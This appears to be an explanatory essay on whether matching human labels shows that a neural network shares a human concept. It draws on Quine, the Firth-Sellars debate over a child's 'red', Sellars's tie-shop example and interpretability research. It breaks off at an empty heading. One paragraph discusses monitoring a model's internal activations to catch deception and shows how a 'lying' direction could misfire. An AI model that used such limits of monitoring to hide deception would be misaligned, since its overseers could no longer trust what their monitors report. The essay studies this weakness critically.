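# Whether behavioural matching establishes that a neural network shares a human concept

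## What it means for a network and a person to share a concept

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from training on examples, not from rules written by a programmer. Neural networks now label photographs, answer questions and write text, and their answers often match people's. Philosophers, cognitive scientists and computer scientists disagree about what the match shows. Some take it as a sign that the network has acquired the concepts people use for the same tasks. Others hold that two systems can give the same answers and have little else in common. The question is older than neural networks, and scientists have long asked it about animals, infants and patients with brain injuries (*How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?*, talk abstract, 2026).

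Here, a concept is what a thinker uses to sort things and to reason about them as one kind. A person with the concept of a sweater can tell sweaters from shoes, and can also work out that a sweater will keep its wearer warm and that a hot wash may shrink it. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, similarly says that a concept applies to some objects and not to others, and that having it also means being able to do certain things with it. A child who has learned addition, for example, can solve sums she has never seen. Accounts differ on what makes two thinkers' concepts the same.

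Now take an image classifier, a network that receives a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Suppose the list holds only "sweater" and "shoe". Engineers run the classifier on a thousand new photographs and show the same thousand to a person, and the two give the same label every time. It is tempting to conclude that the classifier has the person's concept of a sweater. Written out, the reasoning runs:

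1. The classifier and the person received the same pictures.
2. They gave the same label to every picture.
3. Therefore they have the same concept of a sweater.

Freiesleben finds a more general version of this reasoning in machine-learning research. According to this argument, people rely on concepts to perform certain tasks, so networks that now perform those tasks must have developed the same concepts. He is sceptical, and concludes that networks probably learn some human concepts along with others that people do not use.

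Both premises of the argument could be true and its conclusion false, so it needs a further premise, roughly that anything which gives the same labels to the same inputs has the same concept. Nearly all the dispute is about whether that premise, or a weaker version of it, is true.

### From the tested pictures to the concept

We are given only that the classifier and the person agree on the tested pictures. It is easy to confuse this with two other claims, that they agree on every sweater and shoe and that they have the same concept.

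That agreement has an exact measure. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a paper on vision models, defines "Behavioral Agreement" as

B = (1/n) Σ 1[rᵢ ≃ hᵢ],

where n is the number of test items, rᵢ is the model's response to item i, hᵢ is the human response, and the bracket counts 1 when the two match and 0 when they do not. In the sweater case n is 1,000 and B is 1. The correct answer does not appear in the formula, so a mistake that the model and the person both make counts as a match.

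A high B can result from accuracy alone. The same paper gives the expected agreement between two independent observers as mp + (1 − m)(1 − p), where m and p are the shares of items each gets right. This is the chance that both are right plus the chance that both are wrong. If there are only two labels and each observer is right on 95 per cent of the pictures, they will agree on about 90.5 per cent of them, even if they work in unrelated ways. If both are always right, as can happen on an easy test, they must agree on everything.

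Nor does agreement on the test guarantee agreement elsewhere. Freiesleben lists four kinds of cue by which a network might separate sweaters from shoes:

- features that define the class, such as the object's shape
- likely signs that people also use, such as shoelaces
- likely signs that people do not use, such as a texture typical of sweaters
- accidents of the particular picture collection, such as a background that happens to go with one of the labels

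All four could yield the same thousand labels. A shoe with a knitted upper would show whether a label depended on shape or texture, but only if the test included one. Freiesleben also cites a known failure in which a classifier told huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. Its labels match those of a person who looks at the animal when the wolves are in snow and the huskies are not, but it mislabels a husky photographed in snow as a wolf.

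Suppose, though, that the classifier and the person agreed on every sweater and shoe in the world. Philosophers call the set of things to which a concept applies its extension. This can differ from the set of things to which a thinker gives the label, since thinkers make mistakes. Shea (2024), in *Concepts*, warns that the phrase "pick out" hides the difference: a person may pick things out by classifying them, rightly or wrongly, while the concept picks things out by referring to them. To give the argument its best chance, suppose also that all their labels are correct. Their two ways of sorting would then have the same extension. Would they have the same concept?

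Two people who sort things identically might not share a concept. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine (1951) observed that "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" are "perhaps alike in extension but unlike in meaning". If every creature with a heart also has a kidney, and vice versa, then somebody who sorts animals by their hearts and somebody who sorts them by their kidneys will never disagree about an actual animal, but they are still thinking about different things. The presence of a heart implies that the animal has an organ that pumps blood, while the presence of a kidney implies that it has one that filters waste. A heartbeat is direct evidence of a heart, but it is evidence of a kidney only for somebody who knows that the two organs go together. The two people would also disagree about an imaginary animal that had a heart but no kidney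 and cleaned its blood with some other organ. In Quine's account, the extensions coincide through accidental matters of fact.

Shea gives a parallel example involving a single object. Ancient Babylonian astronomers had one concept for the morning star and another for the evening star, without realising that both were the planet Venus. If the two had been a single concept, the astronomers would not have had to discover that the morning star and the evening star were the same object.

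Quine's own views complicate any attempt to build on his example. He thought that for most purposes agreement in extension is as close to sameness of meaning as anyone need care about, and the rest of his paper argues that attempts to say what more is required are circular. The heart and kidney example shows that extension leaves something out, but it doesn't provide a test for what is missing. Someone who shares Quine's doubts could stop at extension, but would then have to say that the two sorters of animals share a concept, even though they would give different reasons for their answers and draw different conclusions from them.

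### Networks, activations and features

As well as comparing behaviour, researchers can look inside the network, and it helps to know roughly what is there.

A neural network consists of many simple units, or neurons, arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. For example, a unit that receives 0.2 and 0.9 and has weights 2 and −1 gets a sum of 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.5. One common function turns every negative number into zero, so the unit would pass on 0. In an image classifier, the first layer takes in the pixel values and the last layer produces a score for each label, with the highest-scoring label taken as the answer.

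During training, a learning algorithm repeatedly compares the network's answers with labels that people have attached to the training pictures, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Nobody specifies which properties of a picture the answers should depend on, so they could depend on shape, texture or snow.

An activation is the number a unit produces for a given input. A layer of 500 units turns each picture into a list of 500 numbers, or a point in a space with 500 dimensions. A feature is a direction or pattern in these activations that researchers treat as a single thing and often name after a human concept. In a layer of just two units, a picture might produce the activations (3, 1). To measure how far they lie along the direction (0.6, 0.8), one multiplies the matching entries and adds the products, which gives 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6. A picture with a higher result has more of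 that feature. Researchers turned to directions because single units, also called neurons, proved hard to label. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that one neuron often responds strongly to several things that look unrelated to a human observer.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use the word "feature" both for something inside the network, such as a direction, and for something in the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the first the vehicle of a representation and the second its content. The forum post *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* gives the example of a classifier that separates animals from objects. Researchers might ask which properties of the image matter to the classifier, perhaps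 fur, scales and feathers, and they might also ask where in the network the information about fur is. A researcher who reports having found "the fur feature" has located a vehicle, but it is a further claim that its content is fur and not some texture that goes with fur in the pictures.

"Concept" has a less demanding meaning in this field than in philosophy. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that can appear in different contexts, and they allow that some concepts in networks may have no natural human description. Under that definition, a network could have a concept without using it to draw any inferences. Saying that a network "has the concept of a dog" may therefore mean much less than saying the same of a child.

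Measuring what happens inside a network can leave the same ambiguity as observing its behaviour. A researcher might name a direction "basketball" because pictures of basketballs score high on it and other pictures do not. Freiesleben notes that if basketballs are the only orange things in the collection, the direction could just as well stand for orange. The husky and snow example has the same problem, but with an output label instead of an internal measurement. By Freiesleben's standard, a part of a network represents a learned concept only if it becomes active for instances of the concept and removing or altering it disrupts what the concept does in the network's predictions.

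### Narrow and broad matching

Behavioural matching is agreement between a model's and a person's responses to the same inputs. It is narrow when researchers compare only labels or similarity judgements, and broad when they also compare inferences.

The sweater classifier can match a person only narrowly, because its only outputs are two labels. Researchers cannot ask it whether a sweater would be useful in the rain. A language model can answer that question and many others, so researchers can test it for broad matching. In cases like Quine's, no number of labels for real animals will distinguish the heart-sorter from the kidney-sorter, but one question about what the organ does should be enough. The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars gave inference this central role in his reply to Roderick Firth about a child who says "red".

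Narrow matching is usually good enough evidence that a person shares a concept. A parent who hears a child call the right things "sweater" reasonably assumes that the child has the rest of the concept or is developing it, because sorting and reasoning have developed together in other children. Nobody has comparable grounds for assuming this about a network. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?*, which is not peer-reviewed, goes further and suggests that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural intelligence. If so, a machine's success may be poor evidence of wider understanding, even where the same success would be good evidence in a four-year-old.

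### Proof and evidence

Saying that behavioural matching "establishes" a shared concept can mean that the match could not occur unless the network shared the concept, so matching is proof. It can also mean that matching is good evidence of a shared concept, though further findings might overturn that conclusion. Some critics deny only that matching is proof.

*Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) puts the case with two clocks that behave alike. Somebody who has opened the first and found a digital mechanism cannot conclude that the second is digital too. In the same way, the paper argues, it is a mistake to infer that a network is a model of human cognition because it predicts human behaviour. The inference is sound only in the other direction: if a network is a plausible model of cognition, on other evidence, then one should expect it to behave in human-like ways. This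 leaves behaviour with real work to do, since a network that fails to behave like a person thereby counts against itself. (Even that needs some care with concepts. Two people who share one may still disagree about a blurred photograph.)

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) argue in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* that matching human behaviour is, by itself, no evidence of a shared underlying competence. They call the inference from one to the other the "ascription fallacy". They are criticising claims about Centaur, a language model that its developers trained further on more than ten million decisions by participants in psychological experiments and proposed as a candidate for a unified model of human cognition. One of their reasons is that Centaur was trained to agree with human responses, so one would expect agreement whatever was going on inside it. Yet their own method for assessing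 artificial systems includes behavioural match as one of its three dimensions.

The two positions are closer than they sound, as a little probability shows. An observation supports a hypothesis to the extent that it is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false:

odds after the test = odds before the test × P(match | same concept) / P(match | different concepts).

Suppose, for illustration, that the odds that the classifier has the person's concept start at 1 to 4. Suppose too that a shared concept would make full agreement certain, while a different one would produce it a quarter of the time. Full agreement is then four times as likely if the concept is shared, so a perfect match brings the odds to even. But if the classifier learned from labels that people gave to very similar pictures, full agreement may be almost certain either way, and a match then barely changes the odds.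 So Da Pelo and colleagues are right about agreement that the training would have produced anyway, but it doesn't follow that all agreement is worthless. Knitted shoes and huskies in snow are informative cases because different concepts would lead to different answers. Williams and colleagues defend behavioural research on similar grounds, arguing that careful studies of edge cases and patterns of breakdown can narrow down the possible mechanisms.

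The clock and Centaur examples are about mechanism, but it is disputed whether a difference in mechanism makes a difference in concept, since both clocks tell the time even though they work differently.

Whether a network shares a human concept matters in practice to anyone who labels its internal states with human names or relies on a machine to take human words as people mean them. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023) argues from theory and experiment that a program that infers what people want from what they do may often be unable to learn their values unless it shares their concepts. Williams and colleagues discuss the hope of catching deception by monitoring a model's internal representations. Philosophers usually define a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false, and a person can say something false without lying, by joking, writing fiction,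 playing a role or being wrong. If a direction in a model's activations separated false statements from true ones, and every falsehood in the test set happened to be a lie, the name "lying" would fit that direction on every test item, but a monitor built on it would also flag a novelist's dialogue.

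## The child who says “red”: Firth's argument and Sellars's reply

Roderick Firth and Wilfrid Sellars disagreed about a young child who has just learned to use the word "red". She says it whenever an adult could truthfully say that something looks red. Firth took this as a reason to credit her with a simple version of the adult's concept of looking red, while Sellars thought the conclusion did not follow. Their dispute was about human knowledge, but Firth's inference, like the one about the sweater classifier, goes from agreement in the use of a word to agreement in concept.

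### Why the child's concept mattered

The child came into the debate because of C. I. Lewis, a Harvard philosopher who had taught both Firth and Sellars. Lewis held that people's knowledge of the world ultimately rests on how things appear to them. Klemick's *Sellars's Core Critique of C. I. Lewis* reconstructs his reasoning as a regress argument. Someone might infer that a tomato is red from the beliefs that it is ripe and that ripe tomatoes are red. Both beliefs could be wrong, so they need support too. If that support always came from further fallible beliefs, Lewis argued, nobody could work out how probable any of them was. "If anything is to be probable, something must be certain," he wrote, and he found that certainty in present experience. In his view, a person may be wrong that the tomato is red, but she cannot be wrong that it looks red to her now.

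Lewis also held that the meanings of words depend partly on appearances. Klemick explains that Lewis analysed a belief about a physical object as an infinite set of predictions about experience. To believe that the tomato is red is to believe that it will look red if one carries it to the window, that it will look red if one checks again in a minute, and so on. On this analysis, "is red" is defined in terms of "looks red".

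The obvious objection is that Lewis has the order backwards. When somebody says that a white cup "looks red" through tinted glass, she is describing how it appears while declining to say that it is red. It is hard to see how she could do that without knowing what it would be for the cup to be red. Sellars pressed the point in three London lectures in March 1956, published as *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*. In his example, a tie-shop assistant learns to say "looks green" only after discovering that electric light misleads him about colours. If the objection is right, nobody can have the concept "looks red" without also having "is red", and an analysis of "is red" that starts from "looks red" is circular.

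In *Coherence, certainty, and epistemic priority*, Firth (1964) distinguished two easily confused claims: that a person cannot understand "looks red" without understanding "is red", and that she cannot be justified in judging that something looks red without already knowing what colour things are. Somebody could accept the first claim and reject the second. Similarly, a person might need to know what a forgery is to understand "genuine banknote", but she need not inspect any forgeries before accepting her change. Lewis's theory of knowledge could therefore still hold even if "looks red" and "is red" depend on each other for their meaning.

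It is still unclear how anyone acquires the concept "looks red". If it requires the contrasting concept "is red", a child apparently could not acquire "looks red" first. Firth used the example of the child to dissolve this difficulty.

### From the child's word to the adult's concept

Firth begins with what he calls a genetic fact, meaning a fact about how children develop. His argument has three steps:

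1. When a child first uses "red" consistently, she applies it to whatever looks red to her, including white things that she sees through red glass.
2. So she says "red" in just the circumstances in which an adult could truthfully say "That looks red to me now".
3. So it is reasonable to say that she uses "red" to express a primitive form of the concept "looks red".

The child says "red" where the adult says "looks red", but Firth warns against confusing concepts with the words people use for them. He also denies that the child loses her early concept when she later learns to distinguish what looks red from what is red. By calling that concept "primitive", he concedes that she cannot fully understand the adult's way of talking until she has learned this distinction.

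Four cases show why he chose "looks red" and not "is red":

| Situation | Is it red? | Does it look red? | What the child says |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ripe tomato in daylight | Yes | Yes | "Red" |
| A white cup behind red glass | No | Yes | "Red" |
| A ripe tomato in green light, looking nearly black | Yes | No | Not "red" |
| A white cup in daylight | No | No | Not "red" |

If Firth is right about children, what the child says matches how the thing looks in all four cases, but matches its actual colour in only two. This comparison is better designed than one that used only daylight, where a thing's look and its actual colour would always match.

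Even so, step 3 does not follow from step 2 alone, because step 2 concerns when the child says “red” and step 3 concerns which concept she expresses by saying it. Firth needs a further premise, roughly that anyone who uses a word in just the circumstances in which an adult could truthfully use another expression has at least a primitive form of the adult's concept.

The table can also be explained without this premise. Perhaps the child is judging what colour things are, and sometimes gets it wrong because she has not yet learned that glass and lighting can mislead her. When the white cup looks red, she believes that it is red. A child reporting appearances and a child naively judging colours would say the same word in all four situations, even though the first would be right about the cup behind the glass and the second would be mistaken.

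The difference might show when we take away the glass and the cup looks white. A child who was only reporting how the cup looked has nothing to take back, since it did look red a moment ago, but a child who judged that it was red must conclude that she was wrong or that the cup has changed colour. To tell which child we have, we would need to know what she thinks follows from "red" and what she thinks it rules out.

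### What Sellars grants and what he denies

Sellars responded to Firth's paper in a series of essays, ending with *The Lever of Archimedes*, the first of his Carus Lectures (1981). He does not dispute the description of when the child says "red", and he is willing to grant that she has some concept, but he denies that it must be a form of "looks red". For Sellars, which concept a person has depends partly on the circumstances in which she uses the word, but also on the word's role in her reasoning and on the concept's wider connections with other concepts.

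An adult's use of "looks red" has some of these connections. If a cup looks red to her, she has some reason to think that it is red, but she gives up that conclusion when somebody mentions the glass. She knows that it may look red to her and not to the person beside her. She can accept both "It looks red" and "It is white", but she would never accept that the whole cup is both red and white. The child in Firth's example does none of this. She has no word for the appearance as opposed to the colour, and nothing in the example suggests that she marks the difference in some other way.

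Sellars gives the child a different concept, which he calls an ur-concept of red ("ur" is German for "original"). She thinks of red as a kind of physical stuff that takes up space in front of her, much as an adult might think of snow or milk. This differs from the concept "looks red to me", which involves a perceiver, because a child absorbed in a bright red ball need not be thinking about herself or her experience. It also differs from the adult's concept "is red", because an adult can contrast being red with merely looking red.

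Firth could object that when the child looks at the white cup through the glass, there is nothing red in front of her, so her word can only be about her experience. Sellars answers this in the same lecture by rejecting the assumption that anyone directly aware of something of a certain basic kind must be aware of it *as* being of that kind. He treats this assumption as perhaps the most basic form of what he calls the Myth of the Given. An adult who knows about glass and eyes may correctly say that what is red in this episode belongs to the child's experience and not to the cup. It doesn't follow that the child thinks of it that way, because she may mistakenly take it for part of the world around her.

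Klemick argues that a similar complaint is central to Sellars's earlier work. There Sellars objected to the idea that "red" means the quality red, and that it does so chiefly because people say it in response to red things. In Klemick's reading, the mistake is to treat meaning as a factual relation between words and things, when it depends partly on how people *ought* to use the words. Firth's circumstances are facts about when the child speaks. They leave out what would make her use of the word correct, which is where the two explanations of the table differ.

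### Does the child lack the concept?

The naive judge of colours is a counterexample to the inference from step 2 to step 3. She says "red" when Firth says the child does, but she is thinking about the colours of objects, not how they look. The inference is therefore invalid, whether or not real children are like her and whether or not we accept the ur-concept.

It is harder to show that the child *lacks* "looks red". Sellars would need to add that nobody has that concept without being able to contrast it with "is red", and that the child cannot draw the contrast. Firth accepts that she cannot draw it and that full understanding requires it. He and Sellars therefore agree that she doesn't have the adult's concept, but they still disagree about whether she has a "primitive form" of it.

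Firth's conclusion is easy to accept if a primitive form is just an ancestor, as a tadpole is an early form of a frog. The adult's use of "looks red" presumably grew out of the child's use of "red". But the adult's use of "is red" did too, so the child's concept is no more a primitive form of one than of the other. Firth's conclusion would then not help Lewis, who needed "looks red" to come first.

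Firth's argument is stronger if he means that the child has only part of the concept "looks red". A beginner who doesn't know about castling is still playing chess. Similarly, Firth could say that the child has the part of the concept that ties it to appearances and will learn the rest later. This also fits his claim that the child keeps the early concept when she acquires a more sophisticated one.

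Sellars left some room for this sort of answer in *Notre Dame Lectures 1969-1986*. He told a questioner that two meanings can be alike in some respects and different in others, and that "sameness" of meaning is often just the ideal case in which two expressions do exactly the same job. One of his examples is "or", which has an inclusive and an exclusive sense. If somebody has only tea, only coffee or neither, "she has tea or coffee" has the same truth value in both senses, but if she has both, it is true only in the inclusive sense. Firth could argue that the child's "red" and the adult's "looks red" are similarly close but imperfect matches.

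But how close do they have to be, and in what respects? Sellars admitted there was no general theory of similarity in meaning, though he thought his own account provided a framework for one. Without such a theory, the child's "red" may be closer to "looks red" in when she says it but closer to "is red" in what she does with it. We could look for evidence in her behaviour. If she points to a "red" cup behind the glass and then, once the glass is gone, searches for the red cup she saw, she has been treating red as something that belongs to the cup. If the change doesn't surprise her at all, that would give Firth some support. Firth's argument is only about when the child says the word, so it can't settle the matter.

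Firth's defenders might instead question how much depends on concepts. Alston (2002), in *Sellars and the "Myth of the Given"*, argues that Sellars failed to rule out a nonconceptual awareness of things in perception. If Alston is right, the child could be aware of a red ball before she has any concept of red. That would suit anyone who, like Lewis, wants knowledge to start from what experience presents. But it would not support step 3, because Firth concludes that the child has a concept, and she could be aware of the ball without one.

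Step 1 also raises an empirical question. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor held that people can think about redness provided only that red things reliably look to them the way they do. *Are There Visual Experiences of Red?*, a blog post on perception and concepts, claims that the evidence suggests the opposite, and that whether red things strike somebody in any particular way probably depends on whether she can already think about them as red. If that is correct, Firth cannot simply assume that things look red to the child as they do to an adult and that she then attaches a word to the look. This claim about development is contestable, but Sellars's objection to the inference does not depend on it.

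### A classifier in the child's place

Now replace the child with an image classifier whose two labels are "red" and "not red". How much of Firth's argument still applies?

It is easy to train a classifier to say "red" in the same circumstances as the child if the people labelling the training photographs are told to go by how each object looks in them. The classifier should then say "red" of a white cup behind red glass, as the child does. If the labellers know the real colours and go by those instead, its answers should match the real colours more closely, as far as the photographs allow.

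A classifier cannot always tell from a photograph whether a cup is red or is white and behind red glass. A digital picture typically stores three numbers for each point, giving the amounts of red, green and blue. In a simplified example, a white cup gives (220, 220, 220). Glass that lets through 90 per cent of the red and 20 per cent of the green and blue changes this to (198, 44, 44), and a red cup without the glass could produce the same numbers. If only the cup is in the frame, the two photographs are identical and the classifier must give them the same label. If a white tablecloth is also in the frame, the glass tints it too, so the photographs differ and training could in principle teach the classifier to take the glass into account. The child can also walk round the glass and look again.

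The words "to me" in step 2 are more of a problem. An adult who says "That looks red to me" is reporting an experience, and Firth assumes that things look some way to the child too. We can't assume this of the classifier. As deVries (2011) points out in *Sellars vs. McDowell on the Structure of Sensory Consciousness*, reliable responses do not settle what to say about sentience, the capacity to have sensations, so the classifier's reliable answers don't justify the assumption either. We can still say that the classifier returns "red" when an adult looking at the same photograph could truthfully say "That looks red to me", but the adult's statement is true because of the adult's experience.

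The inference from the circumstances in which "red" is used to the concept behind it is as weak for the classifier as it was for the child. A programmer could write a short program that averages the three colour values over the object and returns "red" if the red value is more than twice each of the others. It would return "red" for the white cup behind the glass, because 198 is more than twice 44, and "not red" for the same cup without the glass. On a test made up of cases like these, it would match the child perfectly. If matching circumstances were enough, the program would have a primitive form of "looks red", but few people would say that it does.

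Firth could answer that the program would fail on shadows and unusual shades, whereas he meant a child who gets all such cases right. A trained network might get many of them right too. Its agreement with the adult would then be more impressive, but the extra cases would still only be evidence about when it returns "red", and Sellars objects that a concept involves more than that.

The phrase "primitive form" transfers least well to a classifier. It is natural to call the child's concept primitive partly because she will go on to acquire the adult's. In a few years she will say "It only looks red" and draw the right conclusions. A classifier with two fixed labels will not develop further unless engineers retrain it. They could add a third label, "looks red but isn't", and train the classifier on photographs of tinted glass. It would then sort pictures into three groups, but it still could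 not use the third label as an adult does, as a reason not to conclude that the cup is red.

Sellars also credits the classifier with less than the child, to whom he denies one concept but grants another, the ur-concept. Robert Brandom, an American philosopher who developed Sellars's ideas, explains in *Overcoming a Dualism of Concepts and Causes* that for Sellars an observer must be able both to respond reliably to different kinds of stimuli and to take up a position in "the game of giving and asking for reasons". The classifier has only the first ability, as does a parrot trained to squawk "red" at red things, which is Brandom's usual comparison. By this standard the classifier has no concept of red at all, so it lacks even the ur-concept.

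The same standard causes trouble for Sellars, because a child with one colour word is hardly in a position to give reasons. In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*, Sellars claimed that there is an important sense in which one has no concept of the observable properties of physical objects unless one has them all. If he applied this strictly, the child would have no more of a concept of red than the parrot does. He can avoid this by saying that the child has an ur-concept if it grasps a few connections, for instance that red things are in places and that one can see them with one's eyes open. But then a network with a few such connections might qualify as well, and he could not dismiss it just for lacking the adult's full set.

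A language model complicates the comparison because it can say things that Firth's child cannot. Asked about the white cup, it can answer that the cup only looks red, that it would look white without the glass, and that somebody on the other side might see it differently. But a model that has learned only from text lacks the child's ability to say "red" when something red is in front of her. Models that accept photographs as well as text can do both, so an objection based only on the classifier's two labels does not apply to them.

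## How a word's role in inference fixes its concept

Sellars's objection to Firth rests on a view of concepts he developed in the 1950s. To judge that view, we need to know which inferences he means and why he thinks labels are not enough.

### Inferences that depend on content

Most people would accept the inference "It is raining, so the streets will be wet", although it is not logically valid. Logical validity depends only on an argument's form. "It is raining and it is cold, so it is raining" remains valid whatever we put in place of rain and cold. "It is Tuesday, so the streets will be wet" has the same form as the first argument but is a bad argument. Philosophers call an inference material when it is good because of what its words mean or what the world is like.

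Sellars (1953), in *Inference and Meaning*, discusses the argument "It is raining, therefore the streets will be wet". He reports that most empiricist philosophers of the previous generation thought the speaker had left out the premise "Whenever it rains, the streets will be wet", and that restoring it makes the argument formally valid. Others followed David Hume in denying that the speaker was making an inference, and held that past experience had given the speaker a habit of expecting wet streets when it rained. On either view, the material inference from rain to wet streets does not contribute to the meaning of "rain".

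Sellars's case against both views rests on sentences like "If I had released this piece of chalk, it would have fallen". He begins with a simpler one, "If anything were red and square, it would be red". This expresses a rule of logic, not just the fact that all the red squares in the world are red. The rule lets us infer "it is red" from "it is red and square" even for things that don't exist. The chalk sentence seems to express a similar rule, which lets us infer "it fell" from "I released it". But no rule of logic allows that step, so the rule must be a material one. The appeal to habit is even less convincing here. A habit might explain why somebody who sees the chalk released looks at the floor, but the speaker kept hold of the chalk and nobody expects it to fall.

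A defender of the missing premise could say that it is a law of nature, and that laws cover cases that never happen. Sellars would reply that calling something a law, or physically necessary, is another way of endorsing the inference.

So far he has shown only that people need material rules to talk about what would have happened. He concedes that speakers of a poorer language might lack such sentences and still be able to describe what does happen. He needs a further argument to show that material rules help fix the meaning of a descriptive word like "red".

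### Why a trained response is not enough

Sellars agrees that some words must be learned as responses to things, as when people learn to say "red" when they see red things, since otherwise we could not apply language to the world. But he denies that these words get their meaning that way. One of his arguments compares two remarks about German. "'Rot' means red" seems to describe a link between a word and a class of objects. "'Und' means and" has the same form, but there are no objects for "und" to be linked to. The remark means that Germans use "und" by rules like ours for "and", and Sellars thinks the remark about "rot" may work in the same way.

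Sellars also considers the supposed rule "Respond to red objects with the word 'red'". To follow it, a learner would have to recognise that an object was red, which requires the concept the rule was meant to give her. This is a good objection to the idea that she acquires the concept by following the rule. It is less effective against the view that she follows no rule and her parents simply train her, as one might train a parrot. Sellars agrees that training can produce the habit but denies that the habit amounts to a concept. The story of John in the tie shop, from *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*, helps to explain why.

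John sells neckties and has learned his colour words in the usual way, except that he has never looked at anything in abnormal light. Each evening he goes through his stock saying "This is red" and "That is green", and whoever is there nods. Then he has electric lighting installed. His neighbour Jim comes in to buy a tie, and John offers him a green one. Jim says it isn't green and takes him outside, where John sees that it is blue. John suggests that it was green indoors, and then that electricity may change the colour of ties and daylight change it back. Jim replies that this would be an odd change, and John, bewildered, supposes it would.

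The next time somebody in the shop asks John what colour the tie is, he feels inclined to say "green" but says "blue". Sellars points out that John has inferred the colour from what he now knows about the lamps, rather than reporting what he sees. He later learns to say, "It looks green, but take it outside and see." In Sellars's account, someone who says "I see that it is green" commits himself to the claim that the tie is green, while someone who says "It looks green" mentions that claim without committing himself to it.

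Before the lamps arrived, John's colour labels matched everyone else's. They would also match in a daylight test the day after he embarrassed himself, before he had learned to say "looks green". A daylight test would therefore not show whether he knew anything about how light affects colour.

Sellars draws a conclusion about concepts from this. Put in steps, his argument is:

1. Having the concept of green involves being able to tell what colour things are by looking at them.
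2. This involves knowing in what circumstances to look, for instance in daylight and not under the shop's lamps.
3. To know what the circumstances are, one has to notice other things about one's surroundings, and that takes other concepts, including concepts of colour.
4. So nobody can have the concept of green without having a whole battery of concepts.

Someone who thinks a trained response is enough will reject step 2 and ask why it isn't sufficient to say "green" when the light happens to be good. Sellars replies that the light must be suitable and the speaker must also know that it is. This is awkward for his own story, because John had no reason to think about lighting before the lamps arrived. If step 2 is a strict requirement, he may not have had the concept of green. But he and Jim seem to disagree about whether the tie is green, which they could hardly do if John lacked the concept.

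The argument is better read as saying that John had part of the concept and lacked another part. Even at the start, he could do more than label. Jim can correct him because John accepts that carrying a tie outdoors doesn't change its colour. John can therefore infer "It was blue in there" from "It is blue out here", which conflicts with what he said. An image classifier might return "green" for a photograph taken in the shop and "blue" for one taken in the street. Unless something connects the two labels to a single tie with a lasting colour, they don't conflict, so there is no mistake to discover.

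John needs some grasp of lighting, places and objects that keep their colours, but nothing in the story requires him to know what "sour" means. So the argument does not establish Sellars's further suggestion that a person needs *every* concept of an observable property to have one.

Sellars also anticipates an opponent who grants that our concepts of physical colours depend on one another, but thinks they rest on simpler concepts of private sensations that don't depend on one another. He asks how this opponent would persuade us that there are such concepts. Presumably she would ask us to think about what happens when something looks red, but that won't help her if Sellars is right that "looks red" presupposes "is red".

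### From perception to action

Sellars set out a fuller picture of what a speaker has to master in "Some Reflections on Language Games" (1954). Twenty years later he restated it, as Sellars (1974), in *Meaning as Functional Classification*, describing three types of behaviour that he considered essential to any language:

- Language-entry transitions take a speaker from a situation to words. A driver sees a traffic light and thinks, "The light is red."
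- Intralinguistic moves take her from words to other words. She goes on, "So I have to stop. I'll brake now."
- Language-exit transitions take her from words to action. She brakes.

Sellars also calls the last type "language departure transitions". The middle type includes what a competent speaker avoids saying. If someone seriously said "It is raining and it is not raining", we would doubt that she was using "not" as we do. Sellars thinks these avoidances matter much more than the positive patterns. He also thinks children learn all the types together, fumbling at first, rather than mastering one before starting the next.

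The sweater classifier from the beginning has something like the first type of transition and neither of the others. In "Counterfactuals, Dispositions, and the Causal Modalities", another essay from the 1950s, Sellars gives a reason to think the first type is not enough. He argues that words describe objects, rather than merely label them, only because they "locate these objects in a space of implications". Suppose a warehouse worker puts orange stickers on some crates and purple stickers on others, and never makes a mistake. If nothing follows from a crate's having an orange sticker, she has sorted the crates without telling us anything more about them. If an orange sticker means the contents are fragile, it follows that we shouldn't drop the crate or stack others on it, and the sticker now describes what is inside, even though she may put the same stickers on the same crates in both cases.

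Sellars seems to have given two answers to how much correct labelling contributes to a concept. In *Inference and Meaning* he separates a word's application from its "conceptual meaning" and claims that rules of inference determine the whole of the latter. By 1974 he counts responses to perceived objects, and links with action, among the functions by which we classify what somebody says. A woman blind from birth can know that red things are coloured, that ripe tomatoes are red and that drivers stop at red lights. On the earlier view her concept of red need not be missing anything, but on the later view it lacks one of its functions. The same is true of a language model trained only on text. Labels that match a person's would be evidence of one part of the concept on the later view, but only of how the word is applied on the earlier one.

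### Saying that two words do the same job

If a concept depends on a role, we need a way to say that two words have the same role, even when they sound different and belong to different languages. Sellars invented a form of quotation for this purpose. Ordinary quotation marks pick out a word of a particular language, so that "red" is an English word with three letters. Dots pick out any word, in any language, that does the job "red" does in ours. With this notation, "'Rot' means red" becomes:

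"Rot"s (in German) are •red•s.

The sentence classifies the German word, much as "Those pieces are bishops" classifies some pieces of wood. Sellars concludes that "means" is a special form of "are" and does not stand for a relation between a word and a thing.

He compares this with recognising a game played with unfamiliar equipment. Two games may use different materials and motions, but if the same description of correct and incorrect moves fits both, we can say that a piece in one is the queen of the other. What the pieces are made of does not matter as long as players can move them in the required ways. So the dot notation allows a word produced by a neural network to be a •red•, provided it has the same role as our word "red". The network's lack of eyes or neurons like ours would matter only if it prevented the word from having that role.

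The notation is limited because it identifies a job by displaying a word we already know how to use, without explaining what the job is. Sellars believed that one could in principle list the rules instead, but that this would be difficult and perhaps impossible in practice.

### A formal definition of a role

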